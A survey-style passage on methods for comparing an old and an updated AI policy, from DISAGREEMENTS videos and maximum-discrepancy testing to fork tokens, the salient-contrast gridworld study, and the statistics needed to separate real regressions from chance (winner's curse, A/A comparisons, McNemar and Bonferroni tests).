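Automatically checked mathematics provides a clear reward, so training on people's ratings may produce a different pattern. The overall amount of change may also be a poor guide to its effects. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured how far different kinds of training moved the distribution of a model's rollouts. Two moved it almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the retention ratio for the model's earlier abilities was 0.83 for one and 0.95 for the other. The experiment was small, and its original hypothesis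 was that larger movements would explain more forgetting.

### Following both choices for a few steps

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for disagreements that make a difference to where the agent ends up. It produces short videos to help people compare two agents:

1. One agent, the **Leader**, plays the game. At every state, the algorithm also looks up what the other agent, the **Disagreer**, would do.
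2. When their actions differ, the Disagreer splits off and plays by itself for a fixed number of steps, while the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The algorithm returns the game to the disagreement state, and the Disagreer follows the Leader again until they next disagree.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process repeats. This matters because the Leader determines which states the comparison reaches.
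5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements and makes a video of the five most important, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

The ranking uses **last-state importance**. Each agent's Q-values first go onto a scale from 0 to 1, because two agents may value the same state in very different units. An agent's value for a state is its highest Q-value there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values. If the Leader's run ends in state s_L and the Disagreer's in s_D, the importance of the disagreement is

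|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|.

Suppose the two agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is 0. So the measure filters out much of the harmless disagreement that churn produces, as long as the two runs reach the same state before the recording stops.

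Filtering by importance can also hide a change in the agent's goals. Suppose each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. Both states then total 1.1, so the importance is 0, even though the agents strongly disagree about where to go. This is a serious weakness for a feedback-driven update, because users often give feedback to change the agent's goals. Solomon and colleagues' salient-contrast selection avoids this problem by using the gap in score.

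The algorithm also assumes that both agents are deterministic and always take the action with the highest Q-value. If actions were random, an agent could diverge from an identical copy of itself. A developer can make a stochastic policy deterministic for the comparison, but the videos will then show different behaviour from what users will see. In that comparison, an update that lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.99 to 0.55 would produce no disagreements. Many policies, including most language models, also have no Q-values to use for ranking.

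Amitai and Amir tested the videos on people in two studies, comparing them with videos from an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS makes a separate video for each agent, picking the states where the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second best.

In the first study, 74 participants watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, one with limited vision scored 55,000, and one with half the training scored 50,000. Each participant watched one type of video for all three pairs of agents and chose the better player in each pair. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos were right significantly more often for every pair, including the two agents with similar scores.

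HIGHLIGHTS failed partly because of a single clip. It showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, and participants concluded it was indecisive. They could not see what the other agent would have done in the same situation.

The second study had 45 participants and used a simulated motorway. Its agents differed in their priorities rather than their skill. One favoured speed and a clear lane ahead, another favoured speed and the right-hand lane, and the third kept its distance from other cars. Participants saw both types of video and judged which of two agents showed more of a particular trait.

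Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS in only one comparison, between the right-lane agent and the distance-keeping agent. This was largely because the HIGHLIGHTS video happened to show the distance-keeping agent only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, participants did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. The DISAGREEMENTS clips showed the clear-lane agent on an empty stretch where it could drive fast, which made the agent look less careful about distance than it was.

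Participants had no clear overall preference between the methods, and neither study found a significant difference in their confidence or satisfaction. The advantage of showing disagreements was much weaker in the motorway study. That study is closer to a feedback-driven update, because users often want to know whether an agent's priorities have changed, not just whether it plays better. Both types of video also misled people when a few clips were unrepresentative, which is a problem for any plan to show people only one or two contexts.

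### Policies that are nearly deterministic

Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, relax the assumption of determinism a little. They argue that policies in real use are often nearly deterministic, so it is reasonable to concentrate on what is most likely to happen. In their method, a state counts as diverging only if it meets both of these conditions:

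- The policies' most probable actions differ, or the probabilities of those actions differ by more than a set threshold.
- The most probable next states differ, or their probabilities differ by more than another threshold.

The condition on next states removes disagreements with no immediate effect. In one example, two policies choose different actions in the starting state but reach the same next state, so the method does not report the disagreement. The threshold on probabilities also catches changes that DISAGREEMENTS would miss, such as a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55.

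The approximation can flag small changes and miss harmful ones. If two actions are nearly tied and the probability of the leading one falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the most probable action changes, which meets the first condition however high the threshold is. An update might also give a harmful action a 5% chance in states where the old version never took it, and the method ignores this change if the threshold is 10 percentage points. If such states make up 10% of visits and the action has an advantage of −4, the change in return with γ = 0.99 is 100 × 0.10 × 0.05 × (−4) = −2, the same loss as from update B.

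Yao and colleagues' method also explores further than DISAGREEMENTS does. It follows both policies from each diverging state and can split the run again at later divergences. The number of runs can double with each split, so the user sets a limit. The method then groups the diverging states into regions and estimates the effect on outcomes the user has chosen, which need not be the rewards the agent trained on. For each outcome, it reports whether the new policy is better or worse, or that the answer is unknown if the estimate is too uncertain.

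In a navigation task, for instance, the method revealed a trade-off that a single score would have hidden. Going north instead of east in one region, along with two later changes, would collect more reward but leave less time in the area the user preferred.

### Comparing versions on recorded contexts

Splitting off runs requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A less demanding approach gives both versions the same recorded contexts and compares their probabilities without letting either one act. *Before the Next Rollout* (Wang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that use "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of task. A skill that helped the old version may be useless or harmful to the new one, even if its text is unchanged.

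The contexts come from runs that the old version made during training. For each possible next token a in context c, the method calculates how far the update shifted its probability when the model had the skill:

log π′(a | c, skill) − log π(a | c, skill).

It then calculates the same shift with a control text that leaves out the skill's guidance, and subtracts the result from the first shift. If the update has made the model more verbose in general, for example, the subtraction should remove most of that effect and leave the change in how the model responds to the skill.

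To find out which skills had become less useful, Wang and colleagues ran both versions repeatedly from the same starting points, with and without each skill. They then tested whether the recorded contexts could have predicted these declines, using pairs of skills in which one had become less useful and the other more useful. Ranking by the size of the shift alone placed the declining skill higher 52.5% of the time on average across six benchmarks, hardly better than guessing.

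Combining each shift with the advantage of the recorded action, which training had already estimated, improved the result to 80.2%. The combined measure shows whether the update moved probability towards or away from actions that had earned more reward. The size of the shift alone was still better at predicting how much a skill's usefulness had changed, regardless of direction. The samples were small, at 11 to 42 skills per benchmark, but including the advantage helped on all six benchmarks.

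On a benchmark of household tasks, the researchers used several measures to choose five skills at a time for revision. Agents succeeded in 81.4% of familiar environments when the measure took advantages into account. Using only the size of the shift gave 74.6%, which was worse than the 76.4% from choosing the skills that appeared in the most failed runs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed contexts cannot show changes in which states the agent visits. Their method weights disagreements by advantage, as the performance difference lemma does, but it takes the states from the old policy's runs. On the board with the troublesome corner, it would give that corner 1% of the weight, although the new version spends 41% of its time there.

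## Choosing the contexts where two policies differ most

Picking contexts at random is a poor way to show a person what an update changed. Suppose an update changes behaviour in 50 of 10,000 recorded contexts. Someone who watches five at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any change. A computer can instead run both versions on all 10,000 and rank the contexts by how much the behaviour differs, so the person can watch just the top five.

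The main reason to choose extreme examples is therefore to save human effort. Computer time is plentiful, so people should spend their time judging cases where something has changed. Researchers have compared other kinds of model this way since at least 2008, and their results show what extreme examples can and can't establish.

### Pushing two models apart

The idea has roots in research on human vision, where no experiment can cover all possible images. Even if each pixel can only be dark or bright, there are 2⁶⁴ possible eight-by-eight images, about 18 billion billion. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) instead had a computer construct the few images most likely to show that a model is wrong.

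Their simplest example compares two models of how strongly a bright square stands out from a darker background. One model uses the difference in brightness. The other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can run from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. The method holds one model's output fixed while it pushes the other's as low and as high as possible, and then swaps the two models:

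| Held fixed | Image 1 | Image 2 | Other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference = 20 | 10, 30 | 80, 100 | Ratios of 2 and 0.25 |
| Ratio = 1 | 10, 20 | 50, 100 | Differences of 10 and 50 |

According to the difference model, both images in the first row have the same contrast. If people can plainly see that one has more, the difference model is wrong. The second row tests the ratio model in the same way.

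Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of a distorted image and the original, while SSIM compares local structure. Five people picked the better image in each of 200 constructed pairs. At medium and high levels of distortion, they agreed much more often when the two images had the same mean squared error than when the images had the same SSIM. This counts against mean squared error, which gave the same score to images that people consistently judged to differ in quality.

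An extreme image can show that one or both models are wrong, but passing the test does not prove a model right. Wang and Simoncelli therefore recommend the method to supplement ordinary testing on a larger sample. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, later extended the method to groups of models, again for cases where researchers can measure only a few samples.

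### Searching a large pool for disagreement

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, brought the idea to image classifiers and noted its link to McKeeman's differential testing. Their "maximum discrepancy" method searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which two classifiers disagree most, rather than constructing new ones. It measures disagreement by the distance between the classifiers' labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. A disagreement between "chihuahua" and another breed of dog therefore counts for much less than one between "chihuahua" and "watermelon".

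The researchers ran eleven classifiers on 168,000 photographs and kept the 30 biggest disagreements for each pair of classifiers, or 1,650 photographs. Five volunteers checked whether each photograph contained the objects that the two classifiers had named. Exactly one classifier was right in 53.5% of cases. Both were right in 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two different things, and both were wrong in 13.6%. So almost half of even the most extreme disagreements gave no reason to prefer either classifier.

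The number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the collection, so a tester can search a million photographs for the same human effort as a thousand. Showing too few examples is risky, though, because Wang and colleagues found that their ranking of the classifiers became fairly stable only with more than 15 photographs per pair. They also had to drop photographs on which either classifier was less than 80% confident, and keep at most three with the same predicted label.

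Extremes tend to repeat themselves, which is a particular problem for language models. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, compared eight models by finding the prompts to which two models gave the least similar answers. People then picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers warn that simply taking the most extreme prompts may expose the same type of failure over and over. Their method therefore chooses each new prompt x to minimise

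M(f₁(x), f₂(x)) + λ · M(x, prompts already chosen),

where f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' answers, M measures similarity in meaning, and λ sets how much variety matters. If an update made a chatbot both wordier and occasionally reckless, a list without the second term might contain five wordy answers and no reckless ones.

Different answers can also be equally good. Two models asked to recommend a novel to the same reader might choose different ones, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a prompt does little to show which model is better.

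In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. For every pair of the ten models they tested, they found the ten pairs of responses on which the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, then judged which response was better. The top reward model agreed with this judge in 91.6% of its disputed cases and the bottom one in 24.9%. The bottom model had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with fixed questions.

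The bottom model's 24.9% covers only cases that the method selected for strong disagreement. The model may be right about nearly everything else, so the figure does not show that it is wrong three quarters of the time overall.

The result also depends on how the method makes the models' scores comparable. Luo and colleagues rescale each model's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. One unusually high score would therefore push that model's other scores close together. Its largest discrepancies with another model would then mostly be cases where the other model had a strong preference. If strong preferences are usually right, these cases would favour the other model.

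### Starting states where another policy earns more

Reward offers a more direct scale for policies. DELTA, a tool by He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, tests a trained agent by searching for starting states from which a second agent, the challenger, earns more. It works in three stages:

1. For two hours, it looks for starting states that make the agent fail, and it records every run.
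2. It trains the challenger on these recordings alone.
3. For another two hours, it makes small changes to starting states, runs both agents from each one, and reports a fault wherever the challenger's return is higher. It builds mainly on states that led to unfamiliar behaviour, to very different runs or to a large advantage for the challenger.

To test an update, a developer could use the old version as the challenger. Every state the tool reported would then be a regression, as measured by reward. But the developer may learn very little from this list about which version is better overall.

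In the Acrobot task, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses a point for every step it takes. The tested agent scored −81.3 on average and the challengers −84.2, so the challengers were no better and possibly slightly worse. DELTA still found an average of 5,450 starting states from which the challenger won, counting even wins by a single step. The search was also set to favour states where the challenger had an advantage. When the researchers removed that preference, the count fell to 2,238.

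These states can still help a developer repair a policy. He et al. trained the tested agents further on the runs in which the challenger had done better, and average returns rose in all five tasks, including by 12% in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. A developer repairing a policy needs examples of where it goes wrong, and it doesn't matter much whether they are typical, though it does matter when choosing between two versions.

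### Fork tokens

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried a similar search on two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One release answered a set of real users' prompts. The researchers then gave these answers to both releases and calculated a score at every token:

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two releases' next-token probabilities differ. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of those probabilities, which measure how spread out they are across tokens. Dividing by the entropies favours contexts where both releases put most of their probability on a few tokens, but on different ones.

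The researchers called the highest-scoring places fork tokens. At each one, they had each release write 20 short continuations and asked a language model to describe the differences. The differences were real, but none was of much interest, and most were in formatting. In one case, one release opened a formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the other used a single dollar sign in all 20. In another, one release wrote its options as headings and the other put them in bold.

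The score itself may be part of the reason. Suppose an update lowers the probability that a model opens a formula with two dollar signs from 99% to 1%. Suppose it also raises the probability that the model endorses a user's rash decision from 10% to 50%. With only two possible choices in each case, the scores are:

| Change | KL | H₁ + H₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar signs, 99% to 1% | 4.50 | 0.11 | 40 |
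| Endorsing a rash decision, 10% to 50% | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.36 |

The dollar signs score about 110 times as high. A formatting habit can flip almost completely, while a change in judgement may only shift the odds.

The Qwen team's study of mathematical reasoning showed that token-level differences are not always trivial. But a tester can't tell from a divergence score alone whether a particular difference is trivial.

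### Tests chosen without reference to one policy

A developer can also build a fixed set of tests before knowing which versions they will compare. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MPTCS, which runs a group of policies from every candidate starting state. A state's difficulty is the share of policies that fail from it, so if 12 of 15 fail, the difficulty is 0.8. If all of them fail, the method sets the difficulty to zero and rejects the state, because there may be no way to succeed from it.

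To keep the tests varied, MPTCS sorts them into categories by how much the policies' runs differ and how confident the policies are in their actions. It keeps only the hardest test in each category.

The researchers used 15 policies to select tests for four simple video games, then ran the tests on 20 other policies. In every game, the new policies failed these tests more often than tests selected because a single policy had failed them. The gap ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and how the candidate tests were generated. One policy's weaknesses can be a poor guide to another's. When the researchers searched for states that defeated one policy in Breakout, only about 25% of the other policies failed from those states.

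A fixed suite lets developers compare many versions on the same scale, and the update being tested can't influence the choice of tests. But a hard test may be bad at separating two versions. Two policies picked at random from a group of 15 get different results 13% of the time on a test that 14 of them fail, compared with 53% on a test that 7 fail. A fixed suite may also lack the one context in which a new update behaves strangely. A search for disagreement is better at finding unexpected behaviour, though a fixed suite is better for measuring overall performance.

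### The gridworld study

Solomon and colleagues' salient-contrast selection lets people watch two policies side by side, as Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS videos do, but it picks the context with the largest gap in score. The researchers tested it online with 280 participants, after excluding 28 others who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

Participants learned the rules and the point values, passed a short quiz and played three practice games. They then went through five rounds. In each round, they corrected the agent's actions on one board, and the software proposed a replacement from its bank of six policies, some of which avoided lava more strongly than others. What participants saw next depended on their group:

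- **No demonstration** (69 people): They saw a message that the agent had changed, and the software adopted the new policy automatically.
- **Feedback board** (62 people): They watched the old and new policies on the board where they had just made corrections.
- **Random board** (76 people): They watched both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Salient contrast** (73 people): They watched both policies on the board where the scores differed most.

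The last three groups then decided whether to accept the new policy. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

Solomon and colleagues judged every choice in two ways. A choice was locally correct if the chosen policy scored higher on the feedback board, and generally correct if it had the higher average score over the 18 boards. The salient-contrast group made the most generally correct choices, significantly more than each of the other groups. The feedback-board group made the most locally correct choices.

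The difference was largest for harmful updates, which here means any update that did not improve the score:

| | Feedback board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates: correct in general | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates: correct locally | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Agreement that the demonstration showed how feedback had changed the agent | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People who saw the feedback board accepted more than half of the harmful updates, yet felt better informed about what their feedback had done. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups. So asking users which display they find helpful would be a poor way to choose one.

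After the five rounds, the salient-contrast group had the best agents, which averaged 9.77 over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group that saw no demonstration. Participants could then play one more game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group let the agent play most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was clearly significant. It was the only group in which people who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than people who did not, which suggests that they had some idea of when to trust the agent.

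### How far the result goes

The most serious limitation is that the software used the true score to choose the board. To find the biggest gap, it had to run both policies on many boards and score them with the same rewards that defined the right answer, so it could have averaged those scores and told the participant which policy was better.

Outside an experiment, developers rarely have the user's rewards to guide the search. Maximum discrepancy methods avoid this problem by searching only for disagreement, and a person or another model judges afterwards which output is right. The gridworld study shows that people can make good use of a well-chosen board, but it does not show that software could choose one without the user's rewards.

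A measure that ignores reward, such as total variation, may pick out policy churn or formatting habits. A developer could instead estimate the user's rewards from their feedback, but the update relied on the same feedback. If that feedback misrepresented what the user wants, the estimate and the update may be wrong in the same contexts, and the search may miss the worst regressions. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their method of choosing boards may not carry over to other environments.

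They also do not say which boards the software searched. If it searched the same 18 they used for marking, the board on display counted towards the answer, and it affected the average more than any other board did.

Solomon and colleagues partly attribute the poor result for the feedback board to people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. But many of these participants may have judged what they saw correctly. Automatic updates succeeded 74% of the time on the feedback board and 65% on average, so at least 9% of updates must have been better on the feedback board but no better on average. That is about a quarter of the 35% that counted as harmful. If similar proportions held in the feedback-board group, a participant with perfect judgement would still have accepted at least a quarter of the harmful updates, because the board they watched showed a real improvement. Such updates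 can't explain the whole gap between 42.0% and 72.7% unless they were much more common than this minimum, but they do mean that the gap doesn't measure bias alone.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every result in one group with every result in the other. Its statistic, U, can't exceed the number of comparisons. The groups had 73 and 62 people, so the maximum would be 73 × 62 = 4,526 if each person contributed one result, but the paper reports a U of 24,771 for the general comparison between these groups. The test must therefore have counted judgements instead of people.

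For harmful updates, the reported percentages and U fit exactly if 56 of 77 judgements were right in the salient-contrast group and 29 of 69 in the feedback-board group. Several of these judgements may have come from the same person, and people are likely to repeat their mistakes. Someone who rejected an update may also have faced the same choice in the next round. The test treats all the judgements as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

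The main finding would probably still be significant after correcting for repeated judgements. Its reported p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two displays worked equally well, is 0.0002. If repeated judgements had halved the effective sample size, the p-value would rise to roughly 0.008. The feedback board's overall advantage over salient contrast on local choices, which has a p-value of 0.04, would no longer be significant.

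The comparison of final agents does not have this problem, because it has one score per person. In this comparison, salient contrast was significantly better than the random board and no demonstration. But the paper reports no significant advantage over the feedback board, the simplest alternative, so it is less certain that salient contrast leaves people with better agents than the feedback board does.

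The updates were also unusual, because the software only swapped ready-made policies. Six policies form only 15 pairs, so hundreds of judgements covered very few distinct updates. The salient-contrast group may have seen the same few boards repeatedly, and a couple of particularly clear ones could have strongly affected the result.

Because each policy was trained on its own preferences, its behaviour was probably also consistent from board to board. A policy with only a weak preference for avoiding lava will show it wherever lava is in the way, so the user can learn a lot about other boards from one striking example. Retraining on corrections can produce a much less consistent mixture of intended changes, harmless incidental changes and rare failures. The context where the old and new policies differ most might then show a rare failure, from which the user can learn little about the rest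 of the update.

### Seventeen small gains and one large loss

The largest difference can point in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 of the 18 boards and 6 points less on the last. The average change is

(17 × 1 − 6) / 18 ≈ +0.61,

so by the study's general measure the update is an improvement. But if the software picks the board with the largest gap in either direction, the user sees the new policy lose by 6 points. A user who understands the demonstration perfectly will reject the update, and the study would mark that choice as wrong.

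It doesn't take an odd set of scores to produce this conflict. When the largest gap is a loss of 6, the other 17 boards need an average gain of only slightly more than 0.35 to outweigh it. With 1,000 boards, an average gain of 0.007 on the others would be enough. The more contexts the software searches, the less the single largest gap has to do with the average. (Chance also tends to inflate the largest gap in any search.)

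Solomon and colleagues do not report how often the chosen board and the average pointed in opposite directions. It can't have happened often in their study, because the salient-contrast group did better than the random-board group, but its rarity may only reflect how consistent the six policies were. The figure would show how many of the salient-contrast group's mistakes came from the board and how many from the participants.

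Rejecting the update in this example may be reasonable. In the average return, 17 gains of 1 outweigh a loss of 6 on one board, but a user might give the loss more weight, especially if it represents a robot falling down the stairs. Software engineers often take the same view. If an edit makes an online shop slightly faster for most customers but charges one customer twice, they will fix the double charge before releasing the edit.

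The largest difference is thus good evidence on whether an update makes anything much worse, if the search looks for losses, but poor evidence on whether the update is better on average, which is how participants' general choices were scored. Salient contrast doesn't reliably reveal losses either, because it shows a larger gain instead. If the new policy gains 7 points on one board and loses 6 on another, the user sees only the gain.

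Showing the largest gain and the largest loss separately would fix that fault. In the first example, the user would see a gain of 1 next to a loss of 6, but would still not know that the gain was typical. Also showing a few random boards would help, since each has a 17 in 18 chance of showing a gain.

Solomon and colleagues suggest a different combination, showing the user both the feedback board and the salient one. The feedback board shows whether the correction worked where the user made it, and the salient board may reveal a failure elsewhere. Showing both is probably better than showing either alone. But the software selects the new policy to fit corrections made on the feedback board, so that board is likely to make the update look better than it is. Two boards chosen for such different reasons also do not provide an estimate of the average.

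## Telling a real difference from randomness

Two rollouts of the same stochastic policy can differ, so a difference between one rollout of the old version and one of the new may not be caused by the update. Each version produces a distribution of outcomes in each context. Testing whether the update changed that distribution requires repeated rollouts, and extra care if a search picked the context because the two versions seemed to differ there.

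### Where the randomness comes from

The most obvious source of randomness is the policy itself, because the system draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities. The environment adds more. When a robot has to put a carrot on a plate, the carrot starts in a different place each time, and users can reply differently to the same chatbot message.

Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt at a temperature of 0, even though they always pick the most probable token at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text appeared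 78 times, so two replies picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time.

Rounding can make the same model give different replies to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Starting from 10²⁰, a computer that adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that subtracts first gets 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester cannot control. The resulting errors are tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that they can change the chosen token when the top probabilities are close. The rest of the reply may then differ too.

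Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. The new version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

The training seed, which determines things like a network's random starting weights, matters only for some questions. It adds no noise when a developer is deciding whether to replace one finished version with another, because both are already fixed. But if the question is whether a training method tends to produce better policies, one trained policy is only one sample. Reusing the seed may not make training repeatable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites several studies in which non-determinism in the training software alone caused about as much variation as a new seed.

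### How many rollouts it takes

Suppose the old version fails in 5% of rollouts and the new one in 10%. A developer wants a test that detects this difference 80% of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. The number of rollouts needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

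where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Rollouts of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |

Halving the gap more than triples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. A doubling in the rate of a rare failure is harder to detect than a doubling in the rate of a common one, even though a rise from 1% to 2% may matter a great deal if the failure is dangerous.

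A simulator can easily produce a few hundred rollouts, but a physical robot usually cannot, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. Robotics researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials. With 50 trials of each version, a standard test would detect the rise from 5% to 10% about one time in seven.

### Why the largest gap is too large

These figures assume that the developer chose the context before seeing any results. Salient-contrast selection picks the context because of its results, so a difference due to chance is much more likely to be mistaken for a real one.

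Suppose two identical policies succeed half the time in every context, and a developer runs each of them ten times in each of 100 contexts. Their success rates in a context will differ by about 0.18 on average, but the largest of the 100 gaps will typically be about 0.6, as when one policy succeeds eight times and the other twice. To someone watching those rollouts, this will look like a dramatic change. If the developer reruns both policies in that context, the expected difference between their success rates is zero.

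Searching more contexts makes this worse. With 1,000 contexts, the largest gap between the identical policies rises to about 0.73. (DELTA avoids the issue by assuming that everything is deterministic.)

Each measured gap is part real difference and part chance, and chance usually accounts for much of the largest one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a related result about choosing the best-scoring model. When the candidates are equally good, the winner's apparent lead is entirely selection bias, and real differences between the candidates can only reduce that bias.

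*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-measured candidate's gain overstates its true gain. Leaving out a term for errors that all the candidates share, it is

overstatement = (1 − r) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the largest gain lies above the average, which is about 2.5 for 100 normally distributed values. The same reasoning applies to contexts. If σ is 0.25 and r is 0.2, the largest measured gap will be about 0.63 above the average gap. About 0.50 of that is luck and 0.13 is real.

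Ten rollouts of each version per context produce roughly this much noise. With 100 rollouts of each version, the overstatement would fall to about 0.09, but the search would take 20,000 rollouts instead of 2,000.

### Comparing a version with itself

The most direct way to measure how much difference chance produces is an **A/A comparison**, which runs the old version through the whole procedure twice, treating one copy as the update. The procedure must include the search for the largest gap. In the example with 100 contexts, the largest gap in an A/A comparison is at least 0.6 about 70% of the time, at least 0.7 about 23% of the time and at least 0.8 about 4% of the time. So a largest gap of 0.6 between the old and new versions would be no evidence of a change, but one of 0.8 would be worth following up. If the A/A comparison instead used one context chosen beforehand, it would usually give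 a gap near 0.18, which would make 0.6 look remarkable.

Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 replies were in effect an A/A comparison. Researchers check automated diffing agents the same way, by giving them two identical models.

Each A/A comparison takes as many rollouts as the real one and yields only one largest gap, so finding the level that chance exceeds 5% of the time could take hundreds of comparisons. The developer can instead shuffle the results already collected, which needs no new rollouts. For each context, the developer pools the 20 rollouts and splits them at random into two groups of ten, then records the largest gap across all the contexts. This is repeated thousands of times. However, shuffling cannot show whether something else differed between the two sets of runs, such as a busier server, while a real A/A comparison sometimes can.

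Developers can check whether apparent regressions exceed chance by shuffling the version labels. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two generations of a small Qwen model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers per question from each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with 306 questions classed as reliably better and 254 as reliably worse. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 299 worse questions, so chance could have produced the 254.

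The figures suggest that the shuffle moved all ten answers to a question together. Swapping them as a block turns a deterioration into an equally large improvement and never removes it. The shuffle would then amount to tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions, which gives an average of 280 deteriorations and no more than about 299 in 95% of cases. It would test only whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, not whether the individual deteriorations are real.

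Most of the changes were far too large to be chance. The median change was nine answers out of ten, and two identical versions would be expected to differ that much on fewer than one question in 2,000. The small changes are more doubtful, because Cacioli used the same margin of error for every question and counted a change of two or more answers in ten as reliable. On a question that both versions get right half the time, chance alone produces a gap that large about half the time. Shuffling individual answers would have shown how many of the 560 changes could have arisen by chance.

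Relying on a single run is worse. When Cacioli compared two versions of Llama with one temperature-0 answer per question, results seemed to change on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change across the ten samples.

### Fresh rollouts and stricter thresholds

A developer can remove the inflation by using one set of rollouts to choose the context and another to measure the gap there. The new rollouts had no part in the choice, so their average is a fair estimate. About 190 new rollouts of each version are enough to measure a gap in success rates to within 0.1 either way, which adds less than a fifth to the 2,000 rollouts that the search used. The developer should also show people the new rollouts, because the original ones were selected partly by luck.

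A team often picks the best of several models on a set of test questions, trains it further and then asks whether the result is better. Picking the top scorer inflates its score, so the usual practice is to discard that score and run both models on new questions. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the team can safely reuse the old score if it only wants to avoid approving a bad update, because the inflated score sets a higher bar for the new model. Reuse also saves money. The old model doesn't have to be run again, so 256 new answers provide 256 comparisons instead of 128.

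Their guarantee covers only false improvements, and it holds only if the team decides how to train the update before seeing the test results. It doesn't protect a team looking for regressions from false alarms, because bias that inflates the old score can make a harmless update look harmful.

Chen and Li use an exact **McNemar test** to decide whether an update helped. The test ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the update made no difference overall, each remaining question is equally likely to be one it fixed or one it broke, like a coin toss. The classifier update described earlier fixed 50 answers and broke 30. The chance of at least 50 heads in 80 tosses is about 1.7%, so this would count as a real improvement at the 5% level. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test to detect small losses of accuracy.

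A developer who wants to report every context that changed needs a stricter threshold. At the 5% level, 100 unaffected contexts produce about five false alarms. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each context is tested at the 0.05% level. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10% takes about 1,040 rollouts of each version per context instead of 435. Testing all 100 contexts takes more than 200,000 rollouts.

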